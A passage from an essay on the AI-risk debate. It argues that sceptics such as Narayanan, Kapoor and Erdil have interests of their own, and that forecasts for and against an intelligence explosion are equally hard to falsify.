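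Sceptics also have interests. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call their essay the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and planned to turn it into a book in 2027, so their reputations and income are also tied to one answer. Erdil argues that it is too early for a pause, and he works for a company that a pause would hurt. These interests don't show that the sceptics are wrong, just as donations to MIRI don't show that Yudkowsky is wrong.

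The complaint that forecasts of an intelligence explosion can't be proved wrong applies to sceptics' forecasts too. Narayanan says his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past, so he could say he had allowed for an explosion if one came. If none came for ten years, Christiano could say he had given only a 1 in 3 chance, and only for the first year.
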